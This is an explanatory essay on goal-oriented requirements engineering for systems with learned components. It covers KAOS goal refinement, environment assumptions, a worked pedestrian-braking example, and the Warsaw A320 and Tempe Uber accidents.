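# Breaking safety objectives for learned agents into goal hierarchies with explicit environment assumptions

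## What a goal model says and where the environment enters

Goal-oriented requirements engineering is a family of methods for working out what a system must do before anyone writes its software. Engineers start with an objective for the whole system, such as carrying passengers safely, and break it into smaller ones until each is the job of a single program, device or person. The result is a graph called a goal model. It also includes the assumptions engineers make about the world outside the software, and much of the method's value comes from writing these down. Researchers developed the methods in the 1990s on examples such as lifts and ambulance dispatch, and now also apply them to systems with parts that learn their behaviour from data.

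A car that brakes by itself for pedestrians is one such system. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, study a simplified version with two parts: a detector, trained on images, that reports pedestrians, and a conventional controller that brakes when the detector reports one within a set distance. The safety objective is that the car hits no pedestrian. The software receives numbers from a camera and sends a signal to the brakes, but it can't directly control whether the car hits someone, which also depends on the grip of the tyres, the light and where people walk.

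Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, turns this into a general rule. Requirements are conditions on the environment, and one can state them without mentioning the machine. Someone who orders a lift controller wants the lift to come when a passenger presses the button, and does not care which bit changes in memory. A program without bugs can therefore still lead to disaster. Jackson separates such accidents from those caused by programming errors, such as the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine.

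### Domain assumptions, specification, requirement

Software interacts with its environment only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, the events and states that belong to both. For a lift, these are the motor switch and the sensors at each floor. The controller must stop the car at a floor even though the car's position is not a shared phenomenon. It can do so because the lift shaft has regular properties. In Jackson's example, the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car rises a further 8 inches after the motor goes off. A controller that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. Meeting the requirement depends on that 8-inch rise, which is a property of the winding gear and appears nowhere in the program.

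Jackson and Pamela Zave, a fellow researcher in formal methods, condensed this reasoning into a formula that most authors now write as

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for the domain assumptions, which describe the surroundings as they are whatever the software does. S is the specification, which prescribes what the software must do and mentions only shared phenomena. R is the requirement, the condition people want to hold in the world. The sign ⊨ means "entails", so the formula means that if the surroundings are as D describes and the software does what S prescribes, then R holds. Zave sums up the idea's lesson on requirements as "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing", and traces the idea from a 1992 joint paper to "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997).

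Jackson requires R to follow from D and S with no further knowledge of the environment, so anything else the argument relies on belongs in D. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde calls such a derivation a satisfaction argument and adds that its premises must be consistent with one another, because contradictory premises entail any conclusion.

None of this makes D true. Van Lamsweerde's example is a car that releases its own handbrake. The brake should release exactly when the driver wants to drive away, but software cannot sense what the driver wants. The engineers therefore assume that a driver presses the accelerator if and only if he or she wants to start, and that the engine speeds up if and only if someone presses the accelerator. They specify that the software sets the brake control to "off" when the engine-speed variable reads "up". If both assumptions hold and the sensors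 and actuators work, this specification meets the requirement. The second assumption fails on a hot day, when the air conditioning switches on and raises the engine speed. The variable then reads "up", and the software releases the handbrake even though nobody wants to drive away.

The software satisfies S, but the assumption in D that only the accelerator speeds up the engine is false. Testing the code against S would never reveal this error. The repair has to begin with the assumption. Van Lamsweerde suggests releasing the brake only if the engine speeds up while the air conditioning is off, or giving up engine speed as a signal and using a button instead.

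### The vocabulary of KAOS

KAOS has the fullest formal treatment of the goal-oriented methods, and its terms are the most useful to define. In *Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde (2008) defines a goal as a prescriptive statement of intent that the system should satisfy through the cooperation of its agents. The "system" includes both the software and its surroundings, and an "agent" is any active part of it, human or not, that has a role in satisfying a goal. "Component" is less confusing now that "agent" also means an AI system that acts on its own.

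High-level goals need many components. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey, gives the example of safe rail transport, which needs on-board controllers, a tracking system, station computers, a communication network and the passengers themselves. Finer goals need fewer components, and a goal that one component can satisfy alone is a leaf of the model. A leaf goal is a requirement if that component belongs to the new software, and an expectation if it is a person or device outside the software. The software relies on expectations but cannot enforce them. Domain properties, unlike goals, requirements and expectations, are descriptive. Engineers can negotiate, weaken or reassign a goal, but not a domain property such as the stopping distance on ice.

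For the braking car the terms might apply as follows.

| Term | Example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The car hits no pedestrian on the crossing | Software, brakes, driver and pedestrians jointly |
| Requirement | When the detector reports a pedestrian within the set distance, the controller commands the brakes | The braking software |
| Expectation | The brakes apply the force that the controller commands | The brake hardware |
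| Domain property | A faster car needs a longer distance to stop | Nobody |

Van Lamsweerde also recognises domain hypotheses, which are descriptive like physical laws but may turn out false. His example is that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. The sentence about the accelerator was also a domain hypothesis. Counting these hypotheses among the domain properties does little harm, as long as one remembers that they can still be false.

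Terminology varies between authors. Jackson's "requirement" is a goal in KAOS, and his "specification" is the set of requirements on the software. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) uses "assumption" in the narrow sense of an expectation. The logical structure is the same under any of these names. In KAOS terms, subgoals and domain properties together entail the parent goal, and Jackson's D divides into expectations, which somebody has to fulfil, and domain properties, which are outside anyone's control.

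### Four goal patterns

Most safety goals concern what happens over time, and KAOS sorts them by the behaviour they prescribe. Van Lamsweerde and Letier state them in temporal logic, a logic for sequences of states. Time advances in ticks of some smallest unit, the system has one state at each tick, and a given history of states either satisfies a goal or violates it. Four operators cover most needs:

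- □P (always): P holds now and in every later state.
- ◊P (eventually): P holds now or in some later state.
- ○P (next): P holds at the next tick.
- ◊≤d P (within a deadline): P holds in some state no more than d from now.

In the patterns below, C is the condition that activates the goal and T is the target. The arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

| Pattern | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
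| Achieve | □(C → ◊T) | Whenever a passenger calls the lift, it eventually comes |
| Cease | □(C → ◊¬T) | Whenever the crossing has cleared, the car eventually stops braking |
| Maintain | □(C → T) | Whenever the train is moving, its doors are closed |
| Avoid | □(C → ¬T) | Whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car is not on it |

Van Lamsweerde and Letier also have versions of Maintain and Avoid that stop applying once a new condition becomes true. They do not use the theorists' terms "safety" and "liveness" for these patterns, to prevent confusion with goals about safety in the ordinary sense, which can take any of the four forms.

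"Eventually" sets no time limit. The *KAOS Tutorial* (2007) has a goal that a lift eventually takes each caller to the requested floor, and a lift that arrives next year satisfies it. Similarly, a car that stops a few metres past a pedestrian satisfies the goal of eventually stopping. Safety goals of the Achieve kind therefore nearly always need the operator with a deadline. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's ambulance example, the dispatch system must mobilise an available ambulance within three minutes of responding to a call, and that ambulance must be able to reach the scene within eleven. A deadline also makes failure observable. Anyone with a clock can tell after three minutes whether the goal failed, whereas no finite record can show that an "eventually" goal without a deadline failed.

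Some objectives, such as smooth braking, fit none of the patterns because designs meet them to different degrees. The literature calls these soft goals. Engineers use them to choose between designs that all satisfy the strict goals.

### Origins and neighbouring methods

Soft goals come from the non-functional requirements (NFR) framework, which Mylopoulos, Chung and Nixon published in 1992. They asked whether a design meets a quality goal within acceptable limits, and recorded which design choices help or hurt it. Dardenne, Fickas and van Lamsweerde had outlined KAOS a year earlier in *Goal-directed concept acquisition in requirements elicitation* (1991), where they tried the approach on a simple lift, and a full account followed in 1993. Also in 1993, Yu introduced i*, which represents an organisation as a network of actors who depend on one another for goals, tasks and resources. KAOS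 suits safety work best of the three because its goals can be given exact formulas, so each step from goal to subgoals creates a proof obligation. Its attention to the environment owes much to Jackson. Van Lamsweerde writes that the role of assumptions and domain properties in these arguments became apparent only after Jackson's work.

Hazard analysis approaches the same problem by starting from losses. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), as described in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), stakeholders first list the losses they refuse to accept, such as death or a failed mission. Analysts then identify hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss in worst-case environmental conditions, and restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation", which could be a Maintain goal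 in a KAOS model. The two methods differ more clearly in how they treat the environment. For a nuclear plant, STPA analysts count the release of radioactive material as the hazard and allow for wind blowing towards the city. A goal model could rely on the wind blowing away from the city, but only if that were listed among its assumptions.

Leveson and Thomas distrust analyses that examine each component separately and then combine the results, because accidents also arise from interactions between components that all work as designed. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that software typically contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a system where that behaviour is unsafe. The objection also bears on goal models, since they divide the work by component. A modeller can respond that the interactions belong in D, but this works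 only for interactions the modeller knows about.

A goal model sets out what would have to be true for a system to be safe, usually before the system exists. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that those conditions hold and the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. People building such an argument can neglect evidence against its conclusion. Leveson cites the inquiry into the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan, which found that assurance had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for what might make it unsafe.

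### When S comes out of training

In all the examples from the 1990s, somebody writes the specification, S. Jackson requires S to reduce to statements that, under some condition, the machine will cause an event within a certain time or will not permit it. The condition may refer only to the history of phenomena the machine shares with the world. The braking controller's specification can easily meet this requirement, but the detector's cannot, because the detector shares pixel values with the world and nobody can write down which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. Engineers instead train a network on labelled images and use the resulting mapping.

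One of Jackson's examples suggests that designers use trained components where a link between signals and the world exists but nobody can specify it. He imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. He notes that no controller for a conventional lift could do this, because switches and floor sensors cannot identify who pressed which button. A camera and a trained recogniser could now attempt it.

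A goal model can still include the subgoal "The detector reports every pedestrian", but a learned detector has no written specification that a programmer could work from or a reviewer could check the code against. When Bennaceur and colleagues apply D, S ⊨ R to their braking car, S comprises the training data, the trained model, the decision thresholds and the control logic. They ran the car in a driving simulator with YOLOv5s, a small off-the-shelf detector trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs. With weather and clothing contrast fixed, it consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger braking, while its detection of adults was comparatively stable. An earlier batch of 25 varied runs had produced unreliable detection of adults too, so the difference is one of degree. Results from one small detector in a simulator don't measure what current cars can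 do, but they show how S can come to include behaviour that no engineer on the project specified, in this case braking less reliably for children than for adults.

Training also affects D. A detector's behaviour depends on the images it learned from, so the safety argument now needs the extra assumption that the road will resemble those images in the ways that matter. A colleague could have read the false sentence about the accelerator and doubted it, but this assumption usually goes unstated. It is hard to state because nobody knows in advance which resemblances matter.

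Failures are harder to diagnose when the car relies on a trained detector. Bennaceur and colleagues list the possible explanations when the car fails to brake: the domain assumptions (D) are incomplete, the requirement is vague or unrealistic, or S does not deliver what the requirement needs. A failure in extreme fog points to D, since the goal model assumed that pedestrians would be visible. If the car fails to brake for a child crossing in clear weather, no stated assumption has been violated, so the fault lies with S. An engineer could confirm that in a conventional program by reading the specification and then the code, but with a trained detector the engineer has to run more trials and guess which features of the scene to vary.

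## Breaking a safety objective into subgoals

Refinement connects an objective such as "the car hits no pedestrian" to statements about single components. Engineers can ask how the system will meet a goal, which leads to finer goals, or why the goal matters, which leads to the broader goal it serves. Projects rarely start with a clear top-level goal, so van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, recommends doing both in parallel, starting from the faults of the existing system and any available interviews and documents.

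Suppose one goal is that the controller brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian. Asking why gives a higher goal, that the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian, and asking why again gives the goal that the car hits nobody. Asking once more might give "fewer people die on the city's roads", but the questions end there because that outcome also depends on other cars, and this car's parts can't bring it about even together. Going down the hierarchy, the questions end at the leaf goals.

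An engineer who asks why a car must brake arrives at the goal of hitting nobody, and can then consider other ways to achieve it, such as driving slower. Asking why can also reveal that some requirements serve no goal. Van Lamsweerde counts a requirement as pertinent only if the satisfaction argument for some goal uses it.

### AND, OR and cases

An AND-refinement replaces a goal with subgoals that must all hold. In van Lamsweerde's railway example, safe transport requires that trains do not collide and that their doors stay closed while they move. An OR-refinement lists alternatives, each of which would be enough to meet the goal and leads to a different system design. To prevent collisions, a railway can allow only one train at a time on each block (a fixed stretch of track), or it can let trains follow one another if each stays far enough back to stop when the train in front halts suddenly.

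People easily confuse alternatives with cases. A library that promises to satisfy every request for a book might lend a copy if one is on the shelf, and otherwise find one within 15 days. This is an AND-refinement, because the same library has to handle both cases. The choice between running a library of paper books and one of electronic books is an OR-refinement, because the two are alternatives.

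### Three tests of a refinement

Let G be the parent goal, G1 to Gn its subgoals, and Dom the known domain properties. The sign ⊭ means "does not entail". Van Lamsweerde calls an AND-refinement correct if it passes three tests:

- Completeness: {G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊨ G
- Consistency: {G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊭ false
- Minimality: without any one of the subgoals, the others and Dom ⊭ G

Each refinement must be proved complete, meaning that its subgoals are sufficient to achieve the parent goal. For example, the parent goal "the car hits no pedestrian" might have the single subgoal "whenever a pedestrian is in the car's path, the car stops before reaching them". A car that stops, then drives on and hits the pedestrian, satisfies this subgoal but violates the parent goal. The refinement also needs a subgoal that the car stays stopped until the path is clear.

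Consistency rules out contradictory premises, from which any conclusion would follow. Minimality rules out subgoals that the parent goal doesn't need. For example, an engineer might want the detector to report a pedestrian if and only if there is one. The goal of hitting nobody only requires the detector to report a pedestrian whenever there is one. The requirement that it raise no false alarms belongs under a different goal, such as arriving on time.

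A careless engineer can always achieve completeness by assuming more. If Dom contains "pedestrians stay off the road", Dom alone entails the parent goal. The minimality test catches this because every subgoal is then superfluous. The test misses assumptions that are merely optimistic, such as good grip on every road, because the subgoals are still needed to entail the parent goal.

Safety guidance for autonomous systems includes a similar requirement, stated informally. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, describe SACE, a process in which engineers restate the safety requirements at each level of the design. Besides recording which requirement came from which, the engineers must justify that the lower-level requirements are adequate and sufficient. However, Shahbeigi and Hawkins find that neither SACE nor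 AMLAS, its companion for machine learning, gives detailed criteria for judging the requirements on a learned component. The completeness test could be one such criterion, at least where engineers can write the requirements precisely enough to reason from them.

### Refinement patterns

Proving completeness from scratch at every step is tedious. Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996), in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, proposed reusable patterns instead. Someone proves each pattern once, and engineers then fill in its letters. Here are three ways to refine an Achieve goal, □(C → ◊T):

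- By milestone. □(C → ◊M) and □(M → ◊T). The system first reaches an intermediate state M, and from there the target.
- By case. □(C ∧ A → ◊T) and □(C ∧ B → ◊T), where ∧ means "and". A domain property must guarantee that A or B holds whenever C does.
- By guard. □(C → ◊D), □(C ∧ D → ◊T) and □(C → C W T). The system may move to the target only once the guard D holds.

The operator W means "unless": C W T holds if C stays true until T becomes true, or for ever if T never does. (Names vary, and van Lamsweerde files the guard pattern under case analysis.) In his example C is "the train is on its block", D is "the signal shows go" and T is "the train is on the next block". The proof obligation is

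□(C → ◊D), □(C ∧ D → ◊T), □(C → C W T) ⊨ □(C → ◊T)

Suppose the train is on its block. Because of the "unless" subgoal, either it eventually reaches the next block, and the parent goal holds, or it stays on its block forever. If it stays, the signal eventually turns to "go", and a train on its block with the signal at "go" eventually moves on. So the train reaches the next block either way. The formal version takes eleven lines, which nobody has to repeat when reusing the pattern.

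Engineers tend to write down the two subgoals about the signal and forget that the train has to wait for it. They can find the gap by comparing their draft with the pattern, or by using software. Van Lamsweerde describes a tool called FAUST that searches for a history in which all the subgoals and domain properties hold but the parent goal fails. For the draft without the waiting subgoal, it produced a history in which the train goes back to the previous block, so that no train is there to use the "go" signal. Such a counterexample often suggests how to fix the refinement, whereas a failed attempt with a theorem prover gives little clue. But FAUST searches only histories up to a length that the user sets, so it can't show that a refinement has no mistakes.

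When a goal has a deadline, the milestone pattern divides up the time. If the system reaches M within *a* seconds of C, and T within *b* seconds of M, then it reaches T within *a* + *b* seconds of C.

### When one component can take a goal

Refinement stops at goals that a single component can satisfy. In *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, Letier and van Lamsweerde describe a component by the variables it monitors, the variables it controls, and a rule that determines the next values of the controlled variables from what has happened so far. They call a goal realizable by the component if some such rule produces exactly the histories that the goal allows.

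The word "exactly" rules out solutions that are stricter than the goal. In one of Letier and van Lamsweerde's examples, software must keep a mine pump's switch on whenever the water is high, but it cannot observe the water level. It could leave the switch on permanently and never violate the goal, just as a braking system could keep the car parked. They reject this solution because the goal permits the pump to be off when the water is low, and the software could never use that permission.

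They prove that a component cannot realize a goal if and only if at least one of five conditions holds, and they give ways to repair each.

| Condition | Example | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|
| The component cannot observe something the goal mentions | Pump software and the water level | Add a sensor and a goal that its signal be accurate |
| It cannot control something the goal constrains | Pump software sets the switch, not the motor | Add an actuator and a goal that it follow the command |
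| The goal depends on the future | Open the gate if no train will arrive in the next few minutes | Use earlier signs of an approaching train |
| Outside events can make the goal impossible | Send a nearby ambulance when none is free | Weaken the goal, or keep an ambulance near every location |
| The goal has no deadline | The ambulance sets off eventually | Add a deadline |

Dependence on the future can be hard to spot. "The doors are closed while the train is moving" requires the controller to respond to movement in the same instant, but in Letier and van Lamsweerde's model a component can respond only at the next tick.

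The repairs for observation and control do most of the work in safety models. Letier and van Lamsweerde start from the goal that an aircraft's reverse thrust is enabled at the next tick whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway:

□(MovingOnRunway → ○ReverseThrustEnabled)

The autopilot cannot observe whether the aircraft is moving on the runway. The paper therefore assumes that the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning, but acknowledges that this is too strong because a plane can aquaplane. The autopilot cannot observe the wheels either, so a wheel sensor is given the accuracy goal of sending pulses if and only if the wheels are turning. The remaining goal is "enable reverse thrust when pulses arrive", which the autopilot can achieve.

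Control works in the same way, and the "actuator" may be a person. A hospital patient monitor cannot make a nurse come to a bed, but it can raise an alarm there. A further subgoal, that the nurse responds to alarms, is an expectation.

### The braking car worked through

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) has the goal Avoid[PedestrianHit], or □¬PedestrianHit in temporal logic. For illustration, assume that its brakes take hold 0.5 s after a pedestrian comes into view and then slow it at 7 m/s².

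- Distance before the brakes take hold: 13.9 × 0.5 ≈ 6.9 m
- Distance while braking: 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 13.8 m
- Total: 20.7 m

The top goal fails the realizability test. If someone steps out 10 m ahead, the car covers 6.9 m before it starts to brake and is still doing about 44 km/h when it reaches them. No software can prevent this collision at the car's initial speed. The engineers can either weaken the goal to cover only pedestrians who enter the car's path at least 20.7 m ahead, or keep the goal and add a subgoal that nobody steps out any closer. Letier and van Lamsweerde recommend this kind of prevention for safety goals when the failure is intolerable. It suits an ambulance service, which can buy more ambulances. A car maker has no such influence over pedestrians, so it can do little more than hope that the added subgoal holds. The tree below still includes the subgoal so that reviewers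 can see it and object to it.

The next goal down is that the car brakes whenever a pedestrian is in its path:

□(InPath → ◊≤0.5s Braking)

The controller cannot observe whether a pedestrian is in the path, and it sends a signal to the brakes but does not control their force. Applying the milestone pattern twice gives an accuracy goal for the sensing side, a goal for the controller, and a control goal for the brakes:

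- □(InPath → ◊≤0.3s Reported)
- □(Reported → ◊≤0.1s Commanded)
- □(Commanded → ◊≤0.1s Braking)

The deadlines add up to the 0.5 s, which the engineers could divide differently. The accuracy goal must be split again because the detector receives images and cannot observe the road directly. The camera gets 0.1 s of the 0.3 s, and the detector gets the other 0.2 s.

Brakes that engage for an instant and then release would still satisfy these formulas. As with the waiting train, the behavior has to last, so the leaves in the finished tree also specify how long each component must continue.

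- **Avoid[PedestrianHit]**: the moving car never touches a pedestrian in its path. AND-refined into:
  - Pedestrians come into the path at least 20.7 m ahead of the car and do not then move towards it. *Expectation* on pedestrians.
  - The car travels at no more than 50 km/h. *Expectation* on the driver.
  - The brakes take hold within 0.5 s of a pedestrian coming into the path, and keep holding until the path is clear. AND-refined into:
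    - The camera delivers each image of the road ahead within 0.1 s. *Expectation* on the camera.
    - The detector reports a pedestrian within 0.2 s of receiving an image that shows one in the path, and keeps reporting while the images do. *Requirement* on the detector.
    - The controller commands full braking within 0.1 s of a report, and keeps commanding it until the report ends. *Requirement* on the controller.
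    - The brakes apply full force within 0.1 s of the command, and keep applying it until the command ends. *Expectation* on the brakes.

The argument also uses four domain properties:

1. A car that slows from speed v at a constant rate a covers v² ÷ 2a before it stops.
2. Full braking slows the car by at least 7 m/s every second, which a wet road can make false.
3. Nothing hides a pedestrian in the path from the camera.
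4. A stopped car with its brakes on stays where it is.

These are enough for the satisfaction argument. A pedestrian enters the path at least 20.7 m ahead and is visible to the camera. The car travels at most 6.9 m before full braking begins and at most 13.8 m afterward, so it stops in time unless the pedestrian has already left the path. It then remains stopped until the path is clear. The two distances total 20.7 m, which leaves no margin, so a real design would add one.

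Expressed as a distance, the detector's leaf goal is to issue its report by the time the car is 16.6 m from the pedestrian. That is the 13.8 m of braking plus the 2.8 m that the car covers while the controller and the brakes respond. This makes the requirement for a good detector specific enough to test. The goal also passes the classical test of realizability, because the detector observes the image and controls the report. Passing that test does not show whether training on a given set of images can produce a detector that meets the goal.

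Four of the six leaves are expectations, so most of this safety argument depends on people and hardware that the software cannot control. The argument also depends on the domain properties.

### Braking from 50 km/h or slowing down first

The top goal also has an OR-refinement, in which the car limits its speed to, say, 30 km/h near crossings and brakes from there instead of from 50 km/h. The car must still brake, since a car that never brakes can hit people at any speed. At 8.3 m/s, with the same assumptions, the car covers 4.2 m before braking and 5.0 m while braking, for a total of 9.1 m (the two distances are rounded).

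Pedestrians now have to leave only 9.1 m instead of 20.7 m, which is a more plausible assumption. Alternatively, the engineers can keep the 20.7 m and let the time from a pedestrian coming into view to the brakes taking hold rise from 0.5 s to about 1.9 s. The detector could then examine many more images before it reports.

The alternative also moves responsibility for the speed limit from the driver to the software. Keeping to the limit was an expectation in the original tree, but enforcing the lower limit is a requirement because the software does it. The engineers gain control over that leaf but must add others to support it, because the car has to know where the crossings are. Somebody must keep a map of them accurate, and the car must locate itself on that map. The argument also needs a new domain hypothesis, that pedestrians cross only at crossings. Without it, the 20.7 m still applies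 on the rest of the road.

Both trees can pass the three tests, so the engineers have to choose between them on soft goals, most obviously journey time. Every 100 m takes 4.8 s longer at 30 km/h than at 50 km/h. The engineers also have to judge which assumptions they trust more, since a goal model can list the assumptions but can't rank them.

### Whether the top goal is the right one

A correct refinement does not show that the top goal is what people want. Devroey (2010), in *Building a bridge between Goal-Oriented Requirements with KAOS and Event-B System Specifications*, discusses the extreme case of Event-B, a formal method in which engineers prove each step from a general model towards code, and software can generate the final program. Such a program matches its specification, but Devroey points out that it can still contain what he calls business errors, which arise when analysts misunderstand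 what the client asked for.

The braking tree could have several gaps. A car that never leaves its garage satisfies Avoid[PedestrianHit]. The realizability test rejects a component that can only behave that way, but it does not require the finished car to move, so the model needs a separate goal of taking passengers somewhere. The top goal also mentions only pedestrians. A car could satisfy every leaf goal and still hit a cyclist, and neither FAUST nor a theorem prover would report a problem, because both take the top goal as given. Someone has to ask why the goal protects pedestrians, notice that the reason also applies to cyclists, and rewrite the goal.

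## Stating what the environment must do

If one of the braking car's expectations or domain properties is false, the car can hit somebody even though the detector and the controller meet their requirements. In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde calls missing requirements and assumptions the major cause of software failure, though he cites only his own textbook for this ranking. He attributes the omissions to a natural inclination to imagine an ideal system in which nothing goes wrong.

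### How assumptions fail

Physical laws don't fail, but the numbers engineers put into them can be wrong. The formula for braking distance, v² ÷ 2a, still holds on ice, but the assumption that full braking slows the car by at least 7 m/s every second does not. Rain can also make that assumption false for every car in the city at once, and a second set of brakes would not help.

Devices more often fail one at a time, and engineers can test them, duplicate them or hold a supplier to a reliability figure. This applies to brakes, cameras and a closed test environment meant to keep an AI agent's actions from reaching the outside world. People are harder to rely on, partly because they react to the system. A driver who has seen the car brake correctly for months may stop watching the road, so the software's good performance can make the expectation of an attentive driver false. The driver's attention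 is therefore not a domain property.

Many assumptions are reasonable only in some places and conditions. Engineers therefore state an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which they intend the system to work, such as dry city streets in daylight. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2021) point out in *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* that manufacturers design and test driver assistance systems to be safe only in conditions defined in advance. The assumption that the car stays inside its ODD fails when rain starts halfway through a journey. It can also fail unnoticed if the boundary is too vague to tell which side the car is on. Each limit therefore needs a person or system that can detect it, and a plan for what to do when the car crosses it. Heyn and colleagues add that a highly automated car must still be able to stop safely when its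 conditions change without warning.

Learned components also need the assumption that deployment resembles the training data. One of Heyn and colleagues' examples is a sensor that recognises electric arcs in a switchboard so that a circuit breaker can trip in time. Its developers fix the context in which it can work when they choose the training and test data. Ageing parts, new loads or a move to another switchboard can change the arcs, and nobody can then guarantee that the sensor still recognises them. This failure is easy to miss because it can happen without anything breaking or any stated limit being exceeded.

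A better learning algorithm does not remove the assumption. Heyn and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which state roughly that all learning algorithms do equally badly on unseen data when averaged over every way the world could generate data. Developers can expect better results only if they assume something about the data the component will receive.

### Vacuous guarantees

A satisfaction argument shows that, given software that meets its requirements, the goal G holds if the assumptions A hold (A → G). This implication is false only when A is true and G is false, so if A is false, the implication is vacuously true whether or not G holds.

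Strengthening an assumption never invalidates a proof. If an engineer has proved A → G and replaces A with a stronger assumption B, which entails A, then B → G is also true. B → G is often easier to prove, but it applies to fewer situations, and to none if B is a contradiction. The three tests of a refinement do not catch a B that is consistent but optimistic.

Suppose rain reduces the car's braking deceleration from 7 m/s² to 4 m/s². At 50 km/h the car still covers 6.9 m before the brakes take hold, but it then needs another 24.1 m to stop. The total stopping distance rises from 20.7 m to 31.1 m (each figure is rounded separately).

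A pedestrian steps out 20.7 m ahead, as assumed in the argument. The camera, detector, controller and brakes all respond on time, and the brakes apply full force, but the car still hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h. The top goal fails even though all six leaf goals hold and the proof contains no mistake, because one of the proof's premises is false.

The engineers can assume that the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 7 m/s², a weaker assumption that is true on more days. The car then needs about 10 m more to stop, so they must either assume that pedestrians step out at least 31.1 m ahead, which is harder to believe, or limit the car to just under 40 km/h.

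In reactive synthesis, software generates a controller from a formula of the form "assumptions → guarantees", and the controller counts as correct if it makes the whole formula true. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) considers a system built for at most 100 planes. When the 101st arrives, the assumption is false, so the formula holds whatever the system does next. The system may then behave arbitrarily, even where it could still have met its guarantees, whereas a car with a hand-written controller designed for dry roads still brakes in the wet.

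A controller can also satisfy its specification by making an assumption false. In *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018), a robot has to vacuum two rooms while avoiding a cat. The cat might stay in a dirty room forever, so the specification needs the assumption that it eventually leaves each room. The robot can then satisfy the formula in an unintended way by ending the run on its first move, before the cat has had time to leave, which makes the assumption false. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) has a similar case in which a second robot cannot avoid getting stuck, contrary to the assumptions. To prevent this, *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) accepts an assumption only if the system cannot trivially falsify it.

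Engineers can cause the same problem by hand. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn that people may choose assumptions because they make synthesis succeed, not because they describe the real environment. Their example is an arbiter, a controller that shares a data bus between two devices. It must eventually grant every request, but must grant nothing while a third party has locked the bus. It cannot do both if the bus stays locked, so the specification assumes that the bus is never locked (□a, where a means "the bus is active"). Once somebody locks the bus, the specification no longer guarantees anything.

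The weaker assumption □◊a, that the bus always eventually becomes active again, would have preserved every guarantee, and the event would not have violated it. Georgescu and colleagues built software that searches for such weaker assumptions after a violation, and in their five case studies it found ones that kept all the original guarantees.

### The A320 at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a strong tailwind, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died. The systems meant to slow the aircraft started late. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) sets out the conditions for starting them.

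Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so the engines should reverse only on the ground. The software could not directly detect whether the aircraft was on the ground, so the designers used the shock absorbers of the two main landing gears. Reverse thrust became available once both were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers, wing panels that help slow the aircraft, needed either the same condition or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.

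Because of a windshear warning, the crew approached faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. The right gear touched down 770 m along the runway. The left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 m, and until then neither the spoilers nor reverse thrust would work. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, took about four more seconds to start working. By then the aircraft had used much of the 2,800 m runway, and a layer of water covered the rest. It ran off the end at 72 knots (133 km/h).

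The designers' condition combined two assumptions. The first was that an aircraft with both shock absorbers compressed is on the ground. If this holds, the condition prevents reverse thrust in flight, and nothing in the accident contradicts it. The second was that an aircraft on the ground has both shock absorbers compressed, which was false for nine seconds at Warsaw. Letier and van Lamsweerde's assumption about turning wheels can be split in the same way. The speed, the tailwind and the water also lengthened the landing at Warsaw, so a better condition might have shortened the overrun without preventing it.

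### The Uber test car at Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 m away and travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported that the NTSB attributed this to her not being in a crosswalk.

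The system thus depended on the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crossings, as did the slower version of the braking car. The NTSB notes that her crossing violated Arizona law, but that doesn't make the assumption valid, because a domain property has to describe what people actually do, whether or not it is legal.

Uber also relied on the operator. Its system was designed not to use emergency braking to lessen the impact of an unavoidable crash, and left the response to her. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB names her inattention as the probable cause and finds that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But it also describes such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and criticises Uber for lacking effective countermeasures.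 Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was in control. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car to one safety driver.

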